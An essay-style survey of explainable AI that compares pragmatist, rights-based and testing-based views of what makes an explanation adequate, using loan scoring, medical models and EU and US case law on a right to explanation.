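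A physician treating a patient may also have a blood test for an enzyme that correlates with recovery. A positive test adds little to a positive prediction if the brain activity that the model measures also produces the enzyme, but it adds a lot if the enzyme comes from an unrelated process. She cannot tell from the formula which is the case, so she cannot work out how to combine the test with the prediction.

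This model is as readable as Rudin could ask for, but physicians still cannot draw the inferences they need for two of the three purposes. One could reply that they have a good explanation of the model and lack only knowledge of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson can accept this reply, since they do not claim that all the information an audience needs is an explanation *of* the system. The disagreement is then partly about what the word "explanation" covers. But physicians need the information whatever it is called, and a test of faithfulness would not reveal that it was missing.

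### Understanding as the aim

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes that researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation. The first of his three reasons is that explanations in the traditional sense must be true, and he thinks nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decisions. He considers understanding less demanding because people can reach it through useful falsehoods.

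His second reason is that users of AI differ from students of a science. A physics student is supposed to become an expert and master the best explanations available. A parole officer who uses an opaque model will never become a computer scientist, so researchers have to consider what he can understand with the knowledge he has. The third reason is that trusting a model means deciding to act on its output, and that decision depends on a person's goals, resources and attitude to risk. Two people could receive the same explanation of an accurate model and reasonably make different decisions.

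Páez's first reason, that randomness in training prevents anyone from tracing a network's decisions to their causes, is the weakest. Training is over by the time the bank uses its network, and the staff can make true counterfactual statements about the finished network. The other two reasons do not depend on this one.

Páez thinks an explanation must do more than satisfy the user. He criticises van Fraassen's theory for lacking any objectivity, and he argues that knowing what a system does without understanding how it works falls short of the field's goals. He wants people to gain that understanding from simplified models that approximate the opaque one. So, like Fleisher, he faces the difficulty that users need some way to tell where the approximation goes wrong.

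### Fit to the model and fit to the world

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, designed explanations for fake product review detection around their audience and then asked people to rate them. The researchers first interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud as they judged whether reviews were real. The interviewees trusted short, plainly worded reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted contradictions and repeated urging to buy. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and wrote an explanation in the same terms.

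They compared these texts with a common method that highlights the words that most influenced a classifier. They recruited 166 online shoppers, who each saw both kinds of explanation for six reviews and compared them on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). The average ratings all favoured the text.

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
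| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

People clearly preferred the text, but most of the six scales in the table overlap heavily. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so they measured almost the same thing. The study recorded only what people thought of the explanations and did not test whether they became better at spotting fakes. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so nobody saw a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. The highlights came from a different classifier, so participants were not comparing two explanations of the same model.

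In their written comments, participants often treated an explanation as being about both the classifier's reasoning and the review itself, without separating the two. Naveed and colleagues therefore divide adequacy into model-fit and world-fit. An explanation has model-fit if it lets people understand and check how the system reached its decision. It has world-fit if it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess for themselves.

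In one explanation, ChatGPT pointed out that a reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. Any shopper can read the review and decide whether this is suspicious, so the explanation has world-fit. But it doesn't show whether the apparent contradiction affected ChatGPT's classification. The researchers did not test faithfulness, and they instructed ChatGPT to reason like the interviewees rather than reproduce the classifier's logic. By contrast, "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is true of the pneumonia model but misleading about patients. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing explanations for both kinds of fit.

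### Whether a pleasing falsehood can be adequate

If adequacy depends on purpose, a false explanation might be adequate for someone who only wants comfort. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a similar objection to van Fraassen in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). They argued that if context can make anything relevant, anything can explain anything. If van Fraassen restricts relevance, he must accept that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he denied.

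Nyrup and Robinson accept the awkward consequence that a false account can sometimes be a good explanation. They imagine an AI system that predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. The patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. In that context, they say, an astrological account would be a good explanation. They argue that such contexts are rare, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well. If a doctor did offer the relatives astrology, one could object that patients and their families are entitled to the truth. Nyrup and Robinson would rather debate this ethical question openly than settle it through the definition of "explanation".

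The reply works for purposes that involve action. If the bank gives the applicant a false but pleasant reason for the refusal, she will fix the wrong thing and be refused again. Other purposes do not require truth about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, whose highlights look sensible only when its answer is right, would count as explainable to people who only need to know when to rely on it. A pragmatist can accept that and add that the highlights would be useless to an auditor. The main danger is that the explainer chooses the purpose. The pragmatist's definition would allow a bank that wants fewer complaints to count an explanation as adequate if customers accept it.

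### Whether anything is left to standardise

Regulators and developers need rules that cover many systems, and the pragmatist view can allow for such rules even though audiences differ. Nyrup and Robinson say that no single method will produce adequate explanations for every system, but they compare "explainable" to "tall". A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, so whether someone is tall is a matter of fact once the comparison group is named. A standard could similarly require a developer to name the audience and purpose, list the inferences those people must be able to draw, and show that they can draw them.

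Some content may also be useful to many audiences. Nyrup and Robinson describe a sepsis-detection tool that Sendak and colleagues introduced in a hospital. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the cause would not change the treatment. The clinicians' questions would apply to almost any model, and a developer can answer them once in writing.

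This approach has drawbacks. Nobody could rank two products by a single explainability score, and a developer whose model has thousands of uses could not name every audience in advance. Somebody also has to choose the purposes, and Nyrup and Robinson's framework is deliberately neutral about which ones matter. The bank can use it to work out what the applicant would need to know to dispute her refusal, but not whether the bank has to make that dispute possible.

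## The view that people are owed reasons they can contest

Some philosophers and lawyers start from what decision-makers owe the people they decide about, and argue that a bank must make it possible for an applicant it refuses to dispute the decision. In their view, an explanation is adequate when the person affected can use it to judge the decision, challenge it or respond to it. An account of the network could be true and easy to follow, and still give the applicant nothing with which to argue that the bank had treated her wrongly.

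### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested without being told the charge. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. used to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers whom the city fired could find nobody to tell them why.

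Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. The limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. It must also impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to influence the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected when others have power over them. She thinks this interest is strong enough to ground a right only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices are clear cases, but she also includes private institutions that distribute goods people can hardly do without, and credit is often one of these.

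Vredenburgh derives the content of the right from the information these abilities require. To influence a rule or hold somebody to account for applying it, people need what she calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. The bank would have to tell the applicant that it refuses people with both a low income and high debt, and why it considers this appropriate.

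To plan ahead, the applicant needs a causal explanation, which combines the rule with knowledge of what generally causes the behaviour it rewards. Vredenburgh means what causes borrowers to repay, not what causes the network to produce a score. Such an explanation would direct the applicant to changes that make people more likely to repay, not to tricks such as asking for higher credit limits.

One could object that people only need evidence of unfairness, which is easier to provide. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that information.

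Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position would not have filed one. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She has to be told the employer's reason before she can see that it is a bad one. This shows that reasons make unfair rules easier to recognise, although Behm's case suggests that an expert can sometimes recognise such rules without being given the reasons.

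### Why describing a rule does not justify it

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas separate two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if people cannot follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but cannot see why those should be the rules. Explanation methods mostly address inscrutability. Once a rule has been described, people rely on intuition to judge whether it is justified. Their intuition often fails because machine learning is useful partly for finding patterns that nobody would have expected.

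Suppose the bank's network also took five points off anyone who applied after midnight. A faithful explanation would include this rule, and a table of points would let the applicant predict its effect exactly. She still could not tell whether the rule was fair. That depends on whether people who apply at night default more often, and on whether the hour stands in for something else, such as shift work or illness. The same questions apply to income and debt, but she is less likely to ask them because those factors seem sensible.

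Selbst and Barocas therefore want to know why a model has its rules, including what its developers chose to predict and which data and features they used. The model contains no record of these choices, so people can examine them only if somebody wrote them down. Recording them is one purpose of the documentation duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers. Selbst and Barocas ask for more than Rudin does, because a model short enough to read on one page can still contain an indefensible rule.

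### The case for counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a less demanding approach in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They argued that an explanation should help people understand why they received a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result. They thought counterfactual statements could do all three without anyone having to understand the model's inner workings or the company having to publish them.

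In the loan case, the applicant learns from "with an ordinary income you would have scored 45" that her income mattered. If the bank recorded her income wrongly, she has grounds to contest the refusal, and if the record is right, she knows one way to pass next time. The statement doesn't help her if she objects that the rule itself is unfair. Vredenburgh distinguishes her proposal from this one for a related reason: counterfactuals link a model's inputs to its outputs but do not describe what causes people to repay.

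The more practical difficulty is that several counterfactuals are true at once. The applicant would also have passed with an ordinary debt. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that would have produced the desired result, so they need a way to compare changes to different features. One of their measures is

d(x, x′) = Σ over k of |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

Here x is the applicant's real file, x′ is an altered file that the model would approve, and k runs through the features. MAD(k) is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ in feature k. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people vary a lot in that feature. Suppose the applicant would need to earn €4,000 more or owe €3,000 less, and the MAD is €8,000 for income and €2,000 for debt.

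| Change that leads to approval | Size in euros | Size divided by typical spread |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 4,000 | 0.5 |
| Lower debt | 3,000 | 1.5 |

The bank would tell her to reduce her debt if it measured in euros, and to earn more if it used the formula. Neither measure takes account of her circumstances. She may have enough savings to pay off the debt immediately but no prospect of a pay rise.

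Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan made this criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They doubt that the spread of the training data can make different features comparable, or that a change in a feature always corresponds to an action a person can take. They also point out that the model may have changed before the applicant reapplies.

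*What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (Asghari, Birner and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was refused by the company Svea Ekonomi. The refusal surprised him because he had no negative credit record. The company at first said that it did not have to justify the decision. An investigation found that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman, if his mother tongue had been Swedish, or if he had lived in an urban area. In 2018 Finland's non-discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000.

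The company could have told him only that city residents qualified. That would have been true, and he could have acted on it by moving, but he would not have learned that his sex and language had counted against him. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which makes it harder to hide such a rule. But a file with many features has far more counterfactuals than anyone could read, so the company still has to choose which ones to give, and it has an interest in leaving out those that would support a lawsuit against it.

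### What the EU Court of Justice required

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

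Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, and Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves argued in a 2016 paper with Luciano Floridi that the right did not exist.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, despite the refusal.

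An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty even though it had told CK nothing new. CK sued, and the Vienna court appointed an expert, who said she should receive her personal data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

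The CJEU reasoned that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court therefore recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A company is not excused from this duty because the calculation is complex.

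The court ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This parallels the objection that a complete trace of a network does not help anyone understand it. The court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. That comes close to accepting Wachter and colleagues' proposal, although the court only said that national judges could find such an explanation sufficient in a case like hers.

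The judgment combines parts of several views of explanation. The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, and because it must also be intelligible, it has to take the audience into account. The court also required the agency to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had disclosed to CK. But it did not require the agency to defend its rules. CK could learn that her address had lowered her score without learning why an address should matter. The court also did not say which variations a company must mention, or how many.

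Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court held that trade secrets and other people's data deserve protection, but that this cannot justify refusing to provide any information. It ruled that EU law precludes an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected material must instead give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore be unable to check an explanation herself and may have to rely on an official who has seen the formula.

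### How later courts have applied the judgment

The administrative court in Wiesbaden made the requirements more specific in November 2025, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a bank refused an applicant a €5,000 loan in 2018 after SCHUFA supplied a score of 85.96%, which the bank regarded as a greatly increased risk. The applicant had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA sent only general information about the types of data it used, and the regulator considered that enough.

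The court disagreed. It required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on this score, explain how changes in each would affect the score, and say why they help predict creditworthiness. The last requirement begins to address Selbst and Barocas's argument, since it covers part of the justification as well as the rule. SCHUFA may keep its formula secret. It had meanwhile announced a new score that used twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, with published points so that consumers could calculate their own scores. A model this readable would make most of the dispute about explanations unnecessary.

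Other courts have focused on who has the right to an explanation. In December 2023, answering questions from the Wiesbaden court in the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party such as a bank relies heavily on it. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled on 11 June 2026 that the right applies only if such a decision was actually made about the person. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and in 2022 the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its scoring to him. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because a bad score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court overturned that judgment because the lower court had not established that any such decision had been made about him.

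On the same day, the Austrian court held that the macroeconomic statistics fed into a score are not in themselves personal data (PPC Land, *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice may also take a narrow view. Its judges indicated in June that calculating a score does not necessarily trigger the right, and they will rule on 21 October 2026 (Ad Hoc News, 2026).

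Under these limits, a person who suspects that a score harmed her has to show that a decision depended on the score before she can demand an explanation, but she may need that explanation to find out whether the score harmed her.

The law may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in November 2025. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, expected the negotiations to take at least two to three years (*Newsletter Nr. 03/25*, 2025).

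### The AI Act and American credit notices

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from an organisation, such as a bank, that bases a decision about a person on an AI system's output. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help someone refused a loan by an officer who looked at a score. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

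Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that amendments in force since 27 July had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. A bank could answer that the right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system and has no effect until the rules on such systems apply.

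American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty was still in force in 2026, and it applies whether a person or a network made the decision.

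The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against her. A lender that uses a scoring system may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below either the average of applicants who just passed or the average of all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

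The bank could probably defend quite different letters under the three laws.

| Law | What the bank might write | What the law leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | You would have scored 45 with an ordinary income, or 50 with an ordinary debt. The pass mark is 40. | Which changes to mention, and how many |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Our network scored you at 25, mainly because of your income and debt, and our officer followed the score. | What counts as a main element, and how much detail makes an explanation meaningful |
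| US Regulation B | Income too low; debt too high. | Which method of choosing reasons to use, and whether to mention that two factors matter only together |

The American letter would mislead her if she concluded from it that she had to fix both problems. None of the three letters says why the bank thinks its rule is good.

### Whether explanations burden the people they should protect

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale objected to relying on such rights. They argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use them, and that people who have been harmed usually want a remedy more than an explanation. The court cases support them. The German applicant waited more than seven years for a ruling about a €5,000 loan, and CK was still litigating over a €10 phone contract more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour.

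Vredenburgh considers a version of this objection framed as a dilemma. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, while a detailed one may be useful only to experts and people who can afford to hire them. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve this, but it would cost decision-makers too much.

She answers that decision-makers should describe their rules in general terms and that people should get free help from experts. She points to an Australian system that looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly across the year. It sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who could correct them once they knew the general method, even without an explanation of their own cases. She models the experts on welfare caseworkers, who can tell someone which signature is missing from a form. An expert who sees many cases can also notice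 patterns that a single applicant would miss, such as every employer rejecting the same group of people.

This reply deals better with the shortage of time and knowledge than with the model's opacity. Vredenburgh says lenders can produce general descriptions cheaply by building a simpler model that imitates the complex one. But she also says false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who receive them. An imitation will be wrong for some applicants, and an expert who helps for free but sees only the imitation cannot tell which ones.

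Vredenburgh accepts that some processes may allow only abstract and slightly inaccurate descriptions. When the stakes are high and a process distributes harms or entitlements, she would prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. When it distributes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them.

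Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh herself thinks that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process, and that an institution should sometimes offer more ways to get a good instead of better advice on how to compete for it. Experts who help applicants free of charge could collect complaints from those refused and check them for signs of discrimination, but they might learn more, and sooner, by running thousands of files through the bank's network and comparing the scores.

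## The view that testing can replace explanation

A bank can learn a lot from such tests about how its network treats people, even if nobody knows how the network works inside. Some philosophers and doctors think good tests can do most of what people expect explanations to do. They accept that networks are opaque, but think this matters less than others suppose.

### Interpretability as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for this view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the same title, she complains that people call AI interpretable when users can understand it, but do not say what understanding an algorithm would involve. They also do not say whether users should understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it or the reasons that justify it. Describing how someone's neurons fired would not explain why that person gave a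 particular answer, and Krishnan thinks that tracing the pathways through a network does no better at justifying its output.

She also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and should pursue those goals by whatever means work. She does not say that researchers should abandon the concept. Whether means other than interpretability work depends on the goal.

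One goal is justification, and a track record can justify believing a model's output. If 900 of 1,000 past applicants with scores around 45 repaid their loans, a loan officer has good grounds to expect a similar applicant with that score to repay. But a refused applicant may want the bank to justify its decision, and she cannot learn from repayment rates why the bank is entitled to count her debts against her. Krishnan could reply that she could not learn this from a diagram of the network either. The bank's managers have to supply those reasons.

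Tests can also reveal a good deal about fairness. Besides changing the place of birth in its files, the bank can compare how often it refuses people from different groups. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods, developers may be able to address discrimination with fairness metrics and techniques for removing bias. Harmless-looking features can carry information about sensitive ones, so reading the model is not enough to establish that it is fair. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even someone who knows exactly how a model uses such features cannot certify its fairness.

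Testers have to choose a measure of fairness, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, note that people's idea of a fair loan classifier may be too abstract to encode completely. Testers also have to think of the right comparison. If a loan-scoring network took points off people who applied after midnight, a tester who compared men with women might never notice, but someone who could read that rule would know what to test next.

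Safety is harder to establish by testing, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim make this point too, although they think people can do without explanations when a problem is well studied and they have validated the system in real use. Some arithmetic shows how far tests can go. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

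(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of passing all of *n* tests falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, one can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. But if one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, the tests would include only about three of them, and a model that failed on 63% of the group would still have a 5% chance of passing all three. Testers can look for rare cases deliberately, but they need some idea of which ones to look for.

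### What doctors accept without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on evidence that a treatment works when nobody can explain why. His examples included aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they had used to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism was still uncertain.

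In his more striking examples, doctors had an explanation and it misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who received the supplements developed more lung cancer, and died more often, than the control group.

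London concludes that where people know little about causes, they should rely on careful tests of results. Choosing a readable model harms patients if it misses more tumours than an opaque one, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". In an earlier piece, *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and underestimate statistical methods. But the charge of prejudice applies only where the readable model is less accurate, and Rudin denies that it is for structured data such as loan files.

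London also draws an unusual lesson from the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. He says the model was correct about patients who received standard care, but nobody had validated it for deciding who needed care. He therefore wants regulators to limit each model to specific uses, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Developers would test it on several datasets, find where it fails, and compare it with current practice in prospective trials, which follow patients as doctors treat them. They would keep checking it after hospitals started using it.

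A trial might have revealed the problem with the pneumonia model, but patients with asthma could have died during it. A doctor who saw that the model treated asthma as a good sign could have objected before the trial began.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works in the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged algorithm can go out of date. They imagine one that correctly learns that patients who live near a toxic factory are more likely to have severe cancer. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps recommending surgery. The mistake is hard to notice, because removing a harmless tumour looks like a successful treatment. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would expose this overtreatment. This is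 a good objection to relying on past accuracy, but London can accept it, since he asks for trials and continued checks.

The comparison with drugs fits general-purpose models much less well. A drug trial enrols people with a particular condition, gives them a set dose and measures chosen outcomes. London notes that even then, patients in clinics often differ from those in trials. People may use the same chatbot to summarise medical notes and to get advice about a divorce. Nobody can run a trial for every use, and success in one use is weak evidence of success in another.

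### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of when doctors are justified in believing an opaque model. They call it computational reliabilism, and they adapt it from work by Durán and Formanek on computer simulations. In their example, a system called dose-AI calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff may trust a dose because a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. More formally,

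P(next result trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next result trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

The inequality sets no minimum reliability for dose-AI, so a hospital applying the theory would have to focus on the evidence for reliability. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of it.

| Indicator | What a hospital could check |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the results match known solutions and experimental data |
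| Robustness analysis | Whether the doses reflect core features of the model or an artefact, such as a poor simplification |
| History of implementations | Whether earlier work on designing, coding and running such systems succeeded |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists judge the system and its results to be sound |

In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say people may add other indicators, such as a measure of the system's uncertainty, and that the indicators have no fixed ranking. This makes the theory flexible, but two hospitals could weigh the same evidence differently and disagree about whether to trust dose-AI.

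Durán and Jongsma argue that explanation methods cannot replace such evidence. If a second program explains an opaque model, doctors need a reason to believe the second program, which is opaque too. This is a serious problem for a heatmap that nobody has checked, but not for a short rule list that is itself the model. If a good track record can justify trusting an opaque model, it should also be able to justify trusting an opaque explainer, provided that somebody can check the explanations against the model. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as an additional indicator. In one passage they call it necessary, which Véliz and colleagues find hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability is enough.

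Durán and Jongsma say that the theory, which concerns what doctors may believe, does not settle what doctors should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm, but they still have to discuss how to weigh the risks.

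Véliz and colleagues worry that if an opaque system recommends chemotherapy, the patient may be unable to find out whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma would have the system rank several suitable treatments, with the risks of each, so that doctor and patient can choose. This depends on doctors having the time and confidence to disagree with the system. According to *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a summary from the health information forum HIFA, Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that such oversight often amounts to cursory approval, because of time pressure and people's tendency to defer to machines.

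### Whether people are any more transparent

Another argument is that people demand explanations from machines that they do not demand from each other. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. People act on hunches, misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes a study in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other picture. Most participants did not notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had not made.

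Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should still give explanations, but of the kind people give each other, in terms of something like beliefs and goals. They think regulators should not insist on an account of a system's internal workings. Their argument therefore supports a lower standard for explanations, but it does not show that tests can replace them.

Supporters of this view may be right that people overestimate human transparency. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) report on the work, the researchers think this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

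Peters replies that people often regulate themselves by the reasons they give. A loan officer who says she refused someone because of high debt has committed herself to treating other indebted applicants the same way, and she may try to keep that commitment. Her statement then helps others predict her decisions, even if it was a poor account of the original one. A program that writes "high debt" beside a network's score does not change how the network will score the next applicant. Peters claims only that this self-regulation sometimes makes people more transparent than algorithms, and he allows that algorithms may still be more accurate overall.

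Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that people are as opaque as AI systems but argues that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency. On Hill's account, people's minds work in broadly similar ways and change slowly, so others know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, change fast, and may discriminate in ways that no human would think of. Someone who favours testing could reply that this only shows a need for more tests, but testers are most likely to miss strange and unexpected failures.

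### What critics and regulators ask for in health care

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), is the best-known criticism of AI explanations in medicine. They argued that the methods of the time were unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap over a chest X-ray, for example, can mark a region without showing what in that region the model responded to. They argued that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation.

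This was a judgement about the methods available in 2021, and Ghassemi did not dismiss explanations altogether. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. On this view, explanations are more useful to people checking a system than to doctors treating patients. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022, revised 2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues accept some criticisms of explainable AI but regard it as the main protection against loss of control, which they say clinical validation alone cannot prevent.

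American regulators ask for much of the evidence London wanted. In draft guidance of January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that makers of AI-enabled medical devices describe the model and its data, test it on independent data and report how well it works for different groups of patients. Explanation also helps determine which software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided, among other conditions, that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The review condition still applied when the FDA revised its guidance on advisory software in January 2026. American law thus treats explanation and testing partly as alternatives, since developers may not have to show the FDA how well their software works if doctors can check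 its recommendations for themselves.

### Where tests are enough

Testing can best replace explanation when a system does one narrow task many times and people can find out whether it was right. London cites a trial of an autonomous system that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in primary care. Specialists can examine the same patients, count the system's errors, and repeat the test if the cameras or the patients change. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate in 2025, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. How easily people can check the results seems at least as important as autonomy, because an autonomous system that reads retinal images may be safer than an advisory system whose mistakes nobody discovers.

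Lending is less suited to testing than it first appears, because the bank learns whether the people it approves repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. It could find out by lending to a random sample of people who score below 40, but it would probably lose money on many of those loans.

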